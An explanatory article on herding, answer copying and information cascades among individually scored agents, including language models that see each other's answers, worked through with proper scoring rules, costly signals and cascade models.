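# Herding and Answer Copying Among Separately Scored Agents That Can See Each Other's Answers

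## What counts as copying among separately scored agents?

An agent is anyone or anything that gives an answer and receives a score for it. Herding is the movement of answers towards answers that are already visible. Copying is one way herding happens. An agent copies when it submits a peer's answer, or the group's, without adding any information of its own. Herding matters wherever someone puts one question to several people, such as jurors or members of a forecasting website, in the hope that their separate mistakes will cancel out. It now matters in software too, because many systems put the same question to several language models (programs that generate text, such as GPT or Claude) and show each model what the others answered.

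Suppose five agents have to predict whether a certain bill will become law this year. An organiser pays each agent only for the accuracy of its own answer. All five can see a screen that shows the answers so far, and by the end it shows "yes" five times. The organiser can't tell from the screen whether those answers amount to five pieces of evidence or as few as one.

### Signals, reports and scores

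Each of the five agents may know something that the others do not. One has talked to a senator's staff, and another has read the committee's amendments. A private signal is evidence that only one agent has seen. An agent's report is the answer it submits, which can be a bare "yes" or a probability such as 0.7. The organiser combines the reports into a single group answer, the aggregate, for instance by majority vote or by averaging. Copying is possible because an agent's report does not have to reflect its private signal.

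If the reports are probabilities, the organiser needs a score that gives agents no reason to misreport their beliefs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. A standard example is the quadratic score, 1 − (x − p)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not (Conitzer, 2009, *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*). An agent that reports 0.7 scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the bill passes and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it fails. If the agent believes the probability is 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If it exaggerated to 0.9, its expected score would be only 0.75. Some statisticians drop the "1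 −" and use (x − p)², called the Brier loss, for which lower is better (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Both versions rank forecasts in the same order.

### A signal that is right 70 percent of the time

Suppose the bill has a 0.5 probability of passing before anyone looks at evidence (the prior probability). Each agent then receives one private signal, "pass" or "fail", which is right with probability 0.7. The signals are independent given the outcome, so someone who already knows the outcome can't use one agent's signal to help guess another's. An agent that has only a "pass" signal should believe the bill will pass with probability 0.7.

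Now let the agents answer blind, with the screen dark until all of them have committed themselves. Each follows its own signal and is right 70 percent of the time. A majority of three is right when all three signals are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

With five agents, the chances of exactly five, four and three right signals are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, which add up to 0.837. So when each agent is wrong three times in ten, the majority is wrong about one time in six.

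Both figures are instances of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. The theorem, as stated in *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013), is that if voters are independent given the truth and each is right with the same probability above one half, then the majority of an odd-numbered group is more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching one.

Agents can meet the independence condition and still agree often. Two blind agents in the example give the same answer 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), because each agent's signal is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the same point about jurors. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so the next competent juror is more likely to think so too. Agreement above the coin-flip rate is therefore not a sign of copying.

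### Four causes of agreement

The simplest explanation for five "yes" answers is that all the agents found the truth. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) deals with the same problem in working out which websites copy data from which. Two large booksellers will list the same authors and publishers even if neither has ever looked at the other's catalogue. The paper suggests looking at shared mistakes instead. There are many ways to be wrong about a book's publisher and only one way to be right, so two sources that work separately seldom give the same false value. In a worked example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), one shared value that is almost certainly false multiplies the odds of copying by about 49, while each shared true value multiplies them by only about 1.01 (3.89 and 0.01 in natural logs). The test is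 much weaker on yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer. In the 0.7 example, two blind agents are both wrong 9 percent of the time, and whenever that happens they necessarily agree.

Shared mistakes don't prove copying either. The agents may have read the same misleading newspaper article or, if they are language models, learned from much the same text. The effect of shared training or sources is clearly large for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, which each model had answered without seeing the others' answers. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, against one third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which alone would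 raise agreement above one third, but an option that tempts every model is also a common cause of error. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

Newer models also make correlated errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of standard benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Whether two models came from the same company made only a modest difference. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where models judged which of two responses was better, leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 for pairs of one leading and one open-weight model (a model whose parameters anyone can download). The shared cause is therefore not the same for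 all models, and an organiser has some room to choose agents whose errors are less correlated.

How strongly agents' errors correlate depends on how error is measured. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two blind agents in the 0.7 example who honestly report 0.7 or 0.3 have errors that correlate at 0.84, although their signals are independent given the truth. This happens because both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it does not. If one only records whether each agent was right or wrong, as Chen does, the correlation is zero. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, uses the first measure. Spiro asked three models for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, found that their errors correlated at 0.77, and concludes that the three amount to a single oracle with noise. That conclusion seems premature. The models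 may well share biases (all three overestimated the chance of "yes"), but the 0.77 correlation does not establish that they do.

The third cause is reasonable updating. Suppose an agent has a "fail" signal and sees that two peers, who both answered blind, said "pass". Its own signal cancels one of theirs, which leaves one "pass", so it should now put the probability that the bill will pass at 0.7 and answer "pass". From outside, this answer looks just like a copied one. An observer can tell them apart only if the agent reports a probability. An agent that updates reports 0.70 if its own signal was "fail" and 0.93 if it was "pass", while a copier reports the same probability in both cases.

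Language models sometimes behave in ways consistent with updating on evidence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which tested twelve models on nine tasks, each model gave in to the group most on the tasks it found hardest, where a sensible agent would rely more on others. But *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that peers who agree with one another are better at misleading a model that started out right than at correcting one that started out wrong. Updating cannot fully explain this result, because an agent that weighed evidence well would be more confident when it was right, and so harder to sway.

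An agent that moves towards its peers' answers can also be moving towards the truth, as it would have done without seeing them. In a second study, Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, to see whether human forecasts had drifted towards what language models would say. The forecasts had drifted slightly in that direction, with a correlation of 0.20. Once Spiro controlled for their drift towards the eventual outcome, no significant pull from the models remained. This is the right comparison to make, but the study was small, with only about a 23 percent chance of detecting a pull of the size it estimated, so the result is weak evidence that the pull is absent.

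An agent is copying when its own evidence makes no difference to its report. The cleanest test is to change the agent's private signal while keeping the other agents' visible answers the same, and see whether its report changes. Another test is to show the agent answers that it knows are random. A copier will follow them even though an agent that updates reasonably would ignore them.

| Cause of agreement | With the screen dark | Wrong answers in common | If only the agent's own signal changes |
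|---|---|---|---|
| All found the truth | Agreement stays | No more than chance | Report changes |
| Shared training or sources | Agreement stays | Many | Report changes |
| Reasonable updating | Agreement falls | Some, where peers' evidence misled | Probability changes, though a yes/no answer may not |
| Copying | Agreement falls | Many, including one peer's odd mistakes | Report stays the same |

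These causes occur together in real groups, and an agent may copy on hard questions and work out its own answers on easy ones. One round of visible answers is seldom enough to tell the causes apart.

### The agent's accuracy and the group's accuracy

Each agent is scored on its own accuracy, but the organiser wants the aggregate to be accurate. If the first agent in the example follows its signal and the other four repeat its answer, each agent is right 70 percent of the time, just as it would be if it answered blind. The majority answer is then also right 70 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent if all five had answered blind.

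Copying can make a majority vote less accurate. In an example from Berti-Equille and colleagues, three independent sources list the employers of five researchers, and a majority vote gets four right and ties on the fifth. When two more sources copy from the least accurate of the three, one of them with a small change, the majority vote gets three of the five wrong.

The opposite can also happen, with every agent improving while the group does not. Suppose the five agents first answer blind, then see all five answers and switch to the majority's. Each agent's accuracy rises from 70 percent to 83.7 percent, while the majority's stays at 83.7 percent.

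*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Language-model agents voted on which component had caused a failure in a multi-agent system, once after making only their own assessment and once after reading everyone's. On a set of 121 failure logs, with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, the share of individual votes that were exactly right rose from 20 to 36 percent, and the share of cases with a unanimous vote rose from 23 to 69 percent. The accuracy of the group's verdict rose by 1.7 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. In a simulated trading firm, sharing assessments lowered the accuracy of the same model's group verdict by 49 points, because most agents had mentioned the same conspicuous but harmless anomaly and many added it to their votes after reading each other's assessments. The agents were not scored individually,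 so the experiment does not bear on incentives, but it shows that individual and group accuracy can change separately. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) similarly finds, in a mathematical model, that individual accuracy improves under a wide range of conditions that harm the group's.

### What individual scoring does and does not settle

Scoring each agent separately against the truth is attractive because each score depends only on the agent's own report and the outcome, so no agent gains from another's failure. If only the most accurate agent wins a prize, by contrast, each one benefits when the others are wrong. Conitzer gives an example from a prediction market, where traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens. A trader sells even though she has information that favors buying. The others take her sale as bad news and push the price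 down, and she then buys at the lower price. Under individual scoring, she would have no reason to do this.

But an agent can be harmless to its peers and still contribute nothing new. Conitzer gives an example with three agents, where the first two hold the same piece of evidence and the third holds a different one. The event is 70 percent likely given either piece alone and 90 percent likely given both. If each agent reports 0.7 based on its own evidence and the event happens, each earns a quadratic score of 0.91. Yet the organiser could still have arrived at 0.9 without the first agent, but only at 0.7 without the third. In effect, the organiser has rewarded the same evidence twice. If one of the agents could see the others' evidence, it would do better to report 0.9, which would raise its score to 0.99.

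## Why does a proper scoring rule not prevent copying?

A proper scoring rule is meant to get agents to report what they believe. If an agent's belief rises from 0.7 to 0.9 after it reads someone else's evidence, reporting 0.9 is honest. Copying can be honest in the same way, because once an agent has seen a peer's answer, that answer may be the best opinion it has.

### Copying as an honest report

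Suppose an agent believes that the bill will pass with probability q, and reports r. Its expected quadratic score is

q × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q) × [1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The agent's choice of r affects only the last term, which lowers its expected score unless r equals q, so it should report q. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the proof for proper rules in general. For any proper rule, an honest agent's expected score plotted against its belief is a convex curve, meaning that it never bends downwards. (For the quadratic score, the curve is lowest at a belief of 0.5, where it is 0.75, and rises to 1 at either end.) An agent that believes q but reports r has an expected score equal to the height at q of the line tangent to the curve at r, and a tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve.

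The proof holds however the agent arrived at q, which is its probability given everything it knows, including any peer answers it has seen. Suppose an agent has no signal of its own and sees a report of 0.7 from a peer that it knows answered from one signal without seeing other answers. Then q is 0.7, so the agent's best report is also 0.7. Reporting 0.5 to show that it had no evidence of its own would lower its expected score by (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. Under any strictly proper rule, copying the 0.7 has a higher expected score than any other report.

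The organiser can't prevent copying by changing the formula if the score still depends only on the report and the outcome. Any such formula gives a copied 0.7 the same score as a researched 0.7.

Agents also have a reason to look at the screen. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) prove in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* that, under a strictly proper rule, extra information never lowers an agent's expected score and raises it whenever the information might change the agent's prediction. In the example, an agent with a "pass" signal expects to score 0.79. If it is about to see one blind peer's report, its expected score is 0.819, because the report will either raise its belief to 0.845 or lower it back to 0.5.

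### What a second signal is worth

An agent with its own evidence would do best to combine it with the other agents' answers rather than copy them. But agents usually have to work for their evidence, and seeing those answers makes that work less worthwhile.

An agent with no signal reports 0.5 and scores 0.75 whatever happens. With one signal it expects 0.79. With two signals, the signals agree 58 percent of the time, which gives an expected score of 0.869, and otherwise cancel out, which puts the agent back at 0.75:

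0.58 × 0.869 + 0.42 × 0.75 = 0.819

A signal raises a blind agent's expected score by 0.040. An agent that can see a blind peer's report already has an expected score of 0.79 without a signal of its own, and getting one would add only 0.029.

Suppose that getting a signal takes effort worth 0.035 to the agent, in the same units as the score. The blind agent investigates, for a net gain of 0.005. The observing agent would have a net loss of 0.006, so it copies. A third agent sees two reports of 0.7, but if it realises that one is a copy of the other, it faces the same choice as the second agent and copies too. The fourth and fifth agents do the same, so the organiser gets one signal instead of five.

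The organiser cannot detect the copying from the individual scores. Each agent expects a score of 0.79 whether the screen is dark and all five investigate or the screen is on and only one does. But a forecast that combined all five signals would have an expected score of 0.879, compared with 0.79 for a forecast based on one signal and its four copies.

How much an agent gains from investigating depends on how settled the question already looks. In the table, each signal the agent sees is a different blind peer's report.

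| What the agent sees | Its belief | Expected score without investigating | What its own signal would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.040 |
| One signal | 0.700 | 0.790 | 0.029 |
| Two signals that disagree | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.040 |
| Two signals that agree | 0.845 | 0.869 | 0.012 |
| Three signals that agree | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.003 |

Yes/no answers make the problem worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on how people learn from each other's choices, describes a model in which agents can pay for a signal and their choices are simply right or wrong. A second signal is worth nothing in this model. If it agrees with the first agent's answer, it changes nothing, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and copying the first agent is still as good as any other choice. Even a tiny cost therefore stops everyone after the first agent from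 investigating. When agents are scored on probabilities instead, the second signal still has some value.

The value of buying more information still shrinks as evidence accumulates. The survey describes a model by Burguet and Vives in which agents estimate a number, are penalized by the square of their error, and choose how precise a signal to buy. Each agent's estimate reveals its signal exactly, so its successors get all of its information. Precision is one divided by the expected squared error, so an extra unit cuts that error from 1 to 1/2 for an agent that starts with one unit, but only from 1/10 to 1/11 for an agent that starts with ten, most of them learned from its predecessors. Burguet and Vives find that the group keeps learning without limit only if agents can buy very weak signals for almost nothing.

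Copying can even make the group less accurate than agents working alone. In the yes/no example, if the screen shows the first agent's answer wrongly 2 percent of the time, an agent that copies what it sees is right 69.2 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02), compared with 70 percent if it investigates. It copies if the extra 0.8 percentage points are not worth the effort. The survey makes this argument in general terms and points out that the agents are still better off, because the effort they save is worth more to them than the accuracy they lose.

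People do not follow this logic as closely as theory predicts. *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory* reports an experiment in which players could buy a signal at a small cost. In theory only the first player should have bought one, but players bought too many. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, cite several market experiments in which traders also tended to acquire too much information. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the incentive better than it predicts how many people will stop working.

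### Paying several times for the same information

Conitzer analyses a scheme called the individual-rewarding mechanism, in which agents report their evidence and not just a probability. The organiser calculates the probability that each agent's evidence implies, starting from a shared prior, and pays the agent the proper score of that probability. Conitzer proves that an agent that knows only its own evidence can do no better than to report it truthfully. This guarantee does not hold if the agent also knows the others' evidence. It would then generally want to report that evidence too, because doing so would improve the probability on which the organiser pays it.

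In its simplest form the mechanism also pays agents that report nothing, since the prior of 0.5 earns 0.75 by itself. Conitzer removes this by subtracting the score that the prior would have earned. An agent that hands in nothing then gets nothing, but an agent that hands in a copy gets as much as the agent it copied. With the 0.75 subtracted, the organiser of the five-agent example can expect to pay as follows:

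| | Paid to each agent | Paid in total | Gain in the score of the best combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five signals, each agent reports its own | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| One signal and four copies | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Five signals, each agent reports all five | 0.129 | 0.644 | 0.129 |

When one agent reports a signal and four others copy it, the organiser pays as much as for five separate signals but gets less than a third of the improvement. When every agent reports all five signals, the combined forecast is as good as it can be, but the organiser pays for it five times. Larger groups make this worse, because each new agent that repeats the same evidence receives the same payment.

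Conitzer's other mechanisms (marginal, Shapley and pivotal) avoid the repeated payment by paying for what an agent adds to the others' information. Market scoring rules, under which agents take turns revising one shared forecast, also pay only for the change, whereas scoring each agent separately pays again for repeated information. Galanis and Mikhalishchev note that a trader who repeats the previous announcement earns zero for it, and Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, name this saving as an advantage of market scoring rules.

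### When visible answers do less harm

If signals are free, agents that see each other's reports need not lose any information. Suppose the five agents answer in turn, each with a probability. If the first reports 0.7, the second will report 0.845 or 0.5, depending on its own signal, so anyone who sees both reports can work out both signals. The fifth report reflects all five signals, so an organiser can use it alone without losing information. Averaging the five reports does worse, because the first signal influences all of them and the last signal only one. Using the fifth report alone works only if the agents update correctly and the organiser knows the order in which they answered.

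Even a probability sometimes fails to convey the evidence behind it. In an example from Conitzer, two agents each see the result of a different fair coin toss and report the probability that the two results match. Both believe and report 0.5, so neither learns anything from the other's report or gains by copying it. If they could exchange their evidence, both would know the answer and their scores would rise from 0.75 to 1. Conitzer calls this a knife-edge case, because if one coin were even slightly biased, one agent's report would reveal what it had seen. The example is still a reason not to treat all communication between agents as contamination.

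Doubt about whether a peer investigated can restore an agent's incentive to investigate. Suppose an agent thinks there is only an even chance that its peer investigated, and that otherwise the peer picked 0.7 or 0.3 at random. Seeing an answer of 0.7 then moves the agent's belief only to 0.6, and getting its own signal would raise its expected score by 0.037. If the effort of investigating is equivalent to losing 0.035 points, the agent investigates.

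*Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) studies a long-running version of this problem. Each agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one and sees how many of its last few predecessors chose the risky one, but not which of them knew whether it was good. In the main model, uninformed agents who need convincing take the risky option only if all of those predecessors took it. When agents see at least two predecessors, this imitation makes an unbroken run of risky choices better evidence that the option is good. Imitators keep runs going, so the few choices an agent can see are more likely to belong to a long run, and long runs contain more choices by informed agents. (The effect can reverse if agents have to learn from others that the risky option exists.) In the five-agent example, however, imitation does its main damage by discouraging agents from investigating. That can't happen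 in this model, because a fixed share of agents learn the truth without effort.

Seeing a peer's report can also make further work more valuable. Chen and Waggoner give an example for the quadratic score, in which the event has a prior probability of 0.9 and each signal is right with probability 0.8. In the units used here, the first signal is worth 0.015 and the second is worth 0.019 on average. Almost all of the second signal's value comes from cases where the first contradicts the prior, when the second adds 0.069. If the first signal agrees with the prior, the second adds only about 0.001. So an agent that sees a surprising answer from a peer may have more reason to check than an agent that sees nothing.

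Finally, the organiser may not want an aggregate. Someone who plans to consult just one of the five agents gets an expected score of 0.79 from any of them, copier or not, and copying saves four agents the effort of investigating. For this organiser, copying is no worse than having the agents work alone, but it falls well short of what they could achieve together. If all five investigated and then shared their signals, each would expect a score of 0.879. That would add 0.44 to their total score, for extra effort worth 0.14. The first agent's signal helps everyone who comes after it, but as the survey on social learning points out, agents ignore that benefit to others when they decide whether to acquire a signal.

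### Raising the stakes

If observing agents stop working because a signal is worth too little to them, the organiser can make it worth more by multiplying the score by a positive number, which keeps any proper rule proper. Multiplying the quadratic score by ten makes a first signal worth 0.40 and a second 0.29, so both agents investigate at a cost of 0.035. A multiplier of about 1.2 would have been enough to make the second agent investigate.

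But the required multiplier grows quickly as visible evidence accumulates. An agent that sees three agreeing signals needs a multiplier of more than 10 before it will investigate, and an agent that sees four needs about 47. The expected gain from copying also rises in proportion to the multiplier. With a multiplier of 10, an agent that copies a single answer of 0.7 expects to score 0.40 more than it would by reporting the prior, up from 0.04 without the multiplier.

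Larger payments can also make risk-averse agents report less honestly. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes an event has a probability of 0.75 and faces a quadratic score out of 100. An honest report earns 93.75 if the event happens and 43.75 if it doesn't, for an average of 81.25, while a report of 0.5 earns a certain 75. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will take the 75, so the quadratic rule is not proper for that analyst. In the paper's model, multiplying all payments by ten changes the analyst's report as much as making the analyst ten times as risk averse. Higher stakes would therefore push such agents' reports further towards 0.5.

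An organiser with a limited budget can change the shape of the rule instead of its size. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) stresses that any proper rule will elicit a belief an agent already holds, but not every proper rule will get the agent to make the effort of gathering information first. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that when an agent either makes an effort or does not, the best rule is V-shaped, meaning that the curve of honest expected scores consists of two straight lines that meet at the prior. For the bill, with payments between 0 and 1, the organiser would pay 1 if the outcome fell on the side of 0.5 that the agent had chosen and 0 if it did not. A blind agent's signal would then be worth 0.20, five times as much as under the quadratic score. However, the reports would be less detailed, because an agent that believes 0.7 would do equally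 well by reporting 0.9.

This rule best motivates an agent that can't see its peers' answers, but it is worse than the quadratic rule for an agent that can see a peer's 0.7. A single signal of the agent's own can pull its belief back to 0.5 but not past it, so the signal never changes which side the agent should choose. The signal therefore adds nothing to its expected score, and the agent has no reason to work to get it.

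Chen and Waggoner's analysis suggests a way round this. Information is worth most where the curve bends most sharply, so the organiser can move the bend to the belief an agent holds after seeing the screen. With the meeting point at 0.7, the organiser would pay 1 if the agent reported below 0.7 and the bill failed, and 0.43 if the agent reported above 0.7 and the bill passed. A second signal would then be worth 0.12. But the organiser would have to know exactly what each agent had seen and write a new rule for each of them. An agent that only looked at the screen would still expect to collect 0.30.

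## How does a sequence of agents lock in a wrong answer?

When gathering evidence takes effort, agents that can see one another's answers have less reason to do it. But a group can also waste evidence that its members already hold. Suppose every agent receives a private signal without effort, the agents answer one after another, and each sees all the earlier answers. After a few answers, the next agent may do best to ignore its own signal and repeat the earlier answers. When each agent in turn does this, later answers add no information, and economists call the sequence an information cascade. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed the idea independently.

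In Banerjee's opening example, 100 diners choose between two neighboring restaurants. Before any evidence, restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine diners have signals that favor B, but the one whose signal favors A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so she falls back on the 51 percent and also chooses A. She would have done so whatever her signal was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 end up in A, although their combined signals make it almost certain that B is better.

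None of the diners has a bad incentive. Each keeps the whole benefit of a good choice, much as an agent does when an organiser scores it only on its own accuracy. Banerjee contrasts this with an earlier theory in which managers imitate each other to convince an employer that they are right. The diners' copying harms the people further back in the queue, and Banerjee calls this harm the herd externality. If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third and everyone after would have gone to B.

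### Five agents answering in turn

The five agents with 0.7 signals now answer "pass" or "fail" in turn, each trying only to be right. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that an agent tosses a coin when its evidence is evenly balanced.

Agent 1 follows its signal. Suppose it answers "pass".

Agent 2 can infer agent 1's signal from that answer. If its own signal is also "pass", it answers "pass". If its signal is "fail", the two cancel and it tosses a coin. So it answers "pass" with probability 0.85 if the bill is going to pass, and 0.65 if it isn't.

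If agent 3 sees one "pass" and one "fail", the first two agents must have had opposite signals. These cancel, leaving agent 3 in the same position as agent 1. The probability that it sees "pass" twice is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 if the bill will pass and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 if it won't. After seeing "pass" twice, but before looking at its own signal, agent 3 therefore puts the probability of passage at 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.753. A "pass" signal would raise this to 0.877 and a "fail" signal would lower it to 0.567. Both are above one half, so agent 3 answers "pass" whatever its own signal is.

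Agent 4 can work all this out, so it learns nothing from agent 3's answer. Like agent 3, it starts from 0.753 and answers "pass" whatever its signal. Agent 5 does the same. A five-hundredth agent would still start from 0.753, and would see 499 identical answers that together contain less evidence than two signals, because agent 2 may have tossed a coin.

Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that cascades arise well beyond this example, provided there are finitely many possible signals and none is conclusive. If agents kept using their own signals, their answers would eventually make the correct answer almost certain. One more signal could no longer change anyone's choice, so agents would stop using their own. But a cascade can start long before the visible answers are that informative.

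### The chance of a wrong cascade

After two agents, the group has entered the right cascade with probability 0.595 and the wrong one with probability 0.195. With probability 0.21 the two disagree, and the next pair starts over. The long-run chance w of a wrong cascade therefore satisfies w = 0.195 + 0.21w, which gives w = 0.195 / 0.79, or about 24.7 percent. For a signal that is right with probability p, the same steps give

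(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

Waiting for a larger group does not help, because cascades start quickly. The chance that ten agents have answered without starting one is 0.21⁵, or 0.04 percent. A blind majority, by contrast, keeps improving:

| Number of agents | Majority wrong if all answer blind | Majority wrong if they answer in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 24.9% |
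| 11 | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 24.7% |

With 101 agents that cannot see each other's answers, the error is below 0.1 percent. Yet each agent has good reason to look at the others' answers. The fifth agent in a sequence is right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if it relied only on its own signal.

More accurate signals make a wrong cascade less likely but do not rule it out. The long-run chance of one is 14.3 percent when signals are right 80 percent of the time and 6 percent when they are right 90 percent of the time.

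Improving only the first agent's signal can make a wrong cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that agents from the third onwards are better off if the first agent is slightly less accurate than the others than if it is slightly more accurate. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 71 percent of the time and the others' 70 percent. The second agent then copies the first whatever its own signal, and so does everyone after it, so the group is wrong 29 percent of the time. If the first agent's signal is right only 69 percent of the time, the second agent follows its own signal, which gives the third agent two signals to go on. The long-run chance of a wrong cascade falls to about 20 percent. An organiser who takes answers in turn may therefore do better to call on the best-informed agent last. But if agents choose when to speak, the best-informed one probably goes first, because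 it has the least to gain from waiting.

### Coarse answers and full probabilities

After seeing two "pass" answers, agent 3 has a belief of either 0.567 or 0.877, depending on its signal. Later agents can't tell which from a yes/no answer. If agents instead reported exact probabilities in turn, as in the earlier example, later agents could tell, and a mistaken group would eventually correct itself.

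Lee's general result from 1993, as Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise it, is that agents who can choose from a continuous range of actions converge on the right one except in special cases. Banerjee notes that the same happens in a version of Burguet and Vives's model in which signals are free. Agents in that model take turns estimating a number and lose the square of their error.

A long list of possible answers is not enough by itself. In Banerjee's main model the agents can pick any point on a line, but only one point pays anything, and a near miss earns nothing. Each agent has a signal with probability a, and a signal is right with probability b. (A wrong signal points to a random place.) The first agent with a signal follows it, and the next agent without one copies an answer already given, which starts a herd. Even if the group is unlimited in size, the chance that nobody ever picks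 the right point is

(1 − a)(1 − b) / [1 − a(1 − b)]

In Banerjee's model, if half the agents have signals and 70 percent of signals are right, there is a 17.6 percent chance that no agent picks the right answer. In a large group whose members can't see each other's answers, about 35 percent would find it. Banerjee chose tie-breaking rules that minimize herding. Lock-in depends on whether agents' answers change when the evidence changes, and in this model an agent with a weak reason to follow the herd submits the same answer as one with a strong reason.

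Rounded probabilities fall between these extremes. If agents must round to the nearest tenth, later agents can still read each signal until the visible evidence favors one side by five signals. The next agent's probability is then 0.967 or 0.994, depending on its own signal, and it submits 1.0 either way. This starts a cascade, but it is based on much more evidence than one that starts after two yes/no answers.

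| How the agents answer | Long-run chance of settling on the wrong side |
|---|---|
| Yes/no, copying when the evidence is balanced | 30% |
| Yes/no, tossing a coin when it is balanced | 24.7% |
| Yes/no, following their own signal when it is balanced | 15.5% |
| Probability to the nearest tenth | 1.4% |
| Probability to the nearest hundredth | 0.1% |
| Exact probability | 0% |

Asking agents for a probability, even a rough one, therefore helps a great deal when the organiser has to let them see earlier answers. These figures assume that every agent knows how to interpret the others' reports.

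### Counting the same evidence twice

If one agent reports 0.7 and the next reports 0.845, the second report already includes the first, so a later agent should not treat the two as independent evidence. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study agents that make this mistake because they assume each earlier report reflects only the private signal of the agent that made it. Eyster and Rabin find that such agents can herd on wrong answers where rational agents never would, and that they become fully confident even when they are wrong.

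The bill shows how this happens. Say the first two signals are "fail" and the next three are "pass", so that anyone who could see all five would put the probability of passage at 0.7. The agents report exact probabilities in turn:

| Agent | Own signal | Report if it reads the others correctly | Report if it treats earlier reports as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | Fail | 0.155 | 0.155 |
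| 3 | Pass | 0.300 | 0.155 |
| 4 | Pass | 0.500 | 0.033 |
| 5 | Pass | 0.700 | 0.001 |

The naive third agent reads 0.300 as one "fail" signal and 0.155 as two more. It subtracts its own "pass" and is left with two "fail" signals, when it should have one. The fourth agent repeats the mistake with three reports and the fifth with four. The first signal therefore counts twice in the third agent's report, four times in the fourth's and eight times in the fifth's.

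The first signal counts for so much that later agents can never outweigh it. If the first signal is "fail" and all the others are "pass", every naive agent after the first reports exactly 0.5, however many there are. Once there is one more "fail", the reports start moving towards zero and never reverse. So the group always ends up nearly certain of whatever the first signal indicated, and it is wrong 30 percent of the time, compared with 24.7 percent for rational agents that give only yes/no answers and toss coins. The naive group's answer is also more misleading, because its agents think the question is settled, whereas a rational agent in a cascade knows that the visible answers have about a one in four chance of being wrong.

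This calculation assumes that readers don't discount repeated opinions at all, whereas real readers probably discount them somewhat. But an agent may lack the information to discount them correctly. A person or language model that receives five probabilities in no particular order, without knowing who had seen whose report, cannot work out how much of the evidence is repeated. Asking agents for probabilities therefore removes the cascade problem only if they also know which reports each agent had seen.

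### Laboratory tests

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran the standard test of the model. Six participants earned cash for correctly guessing which of two urns the experimenters had picked. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn, a signal that is right two times in three, and then announced a guess to the others. In the sessions with this design, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible.

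That is good evidence that paying people for their own accuracy does not stop cascades. It is weaker evidence of why people follow earlier guesses. Because the urns were symmetrical, someone who counts the earlier guesses and follows the majority makes the same choice as someone who calculates the probabilities. The participants may have understood that later guesses in a run carried no information, or they may have treated every guess as fresh evidence.

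Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, kept Anderson and Holt's basic procedure but changed what participants were paid for. When each participant was paid for making a correct decision, cascades appeared as before. They became much rarer when everyone was paid according to whether the majority was right. Substantial cascades appeared again when participants were paid more for agreeing with the majority than for being right.

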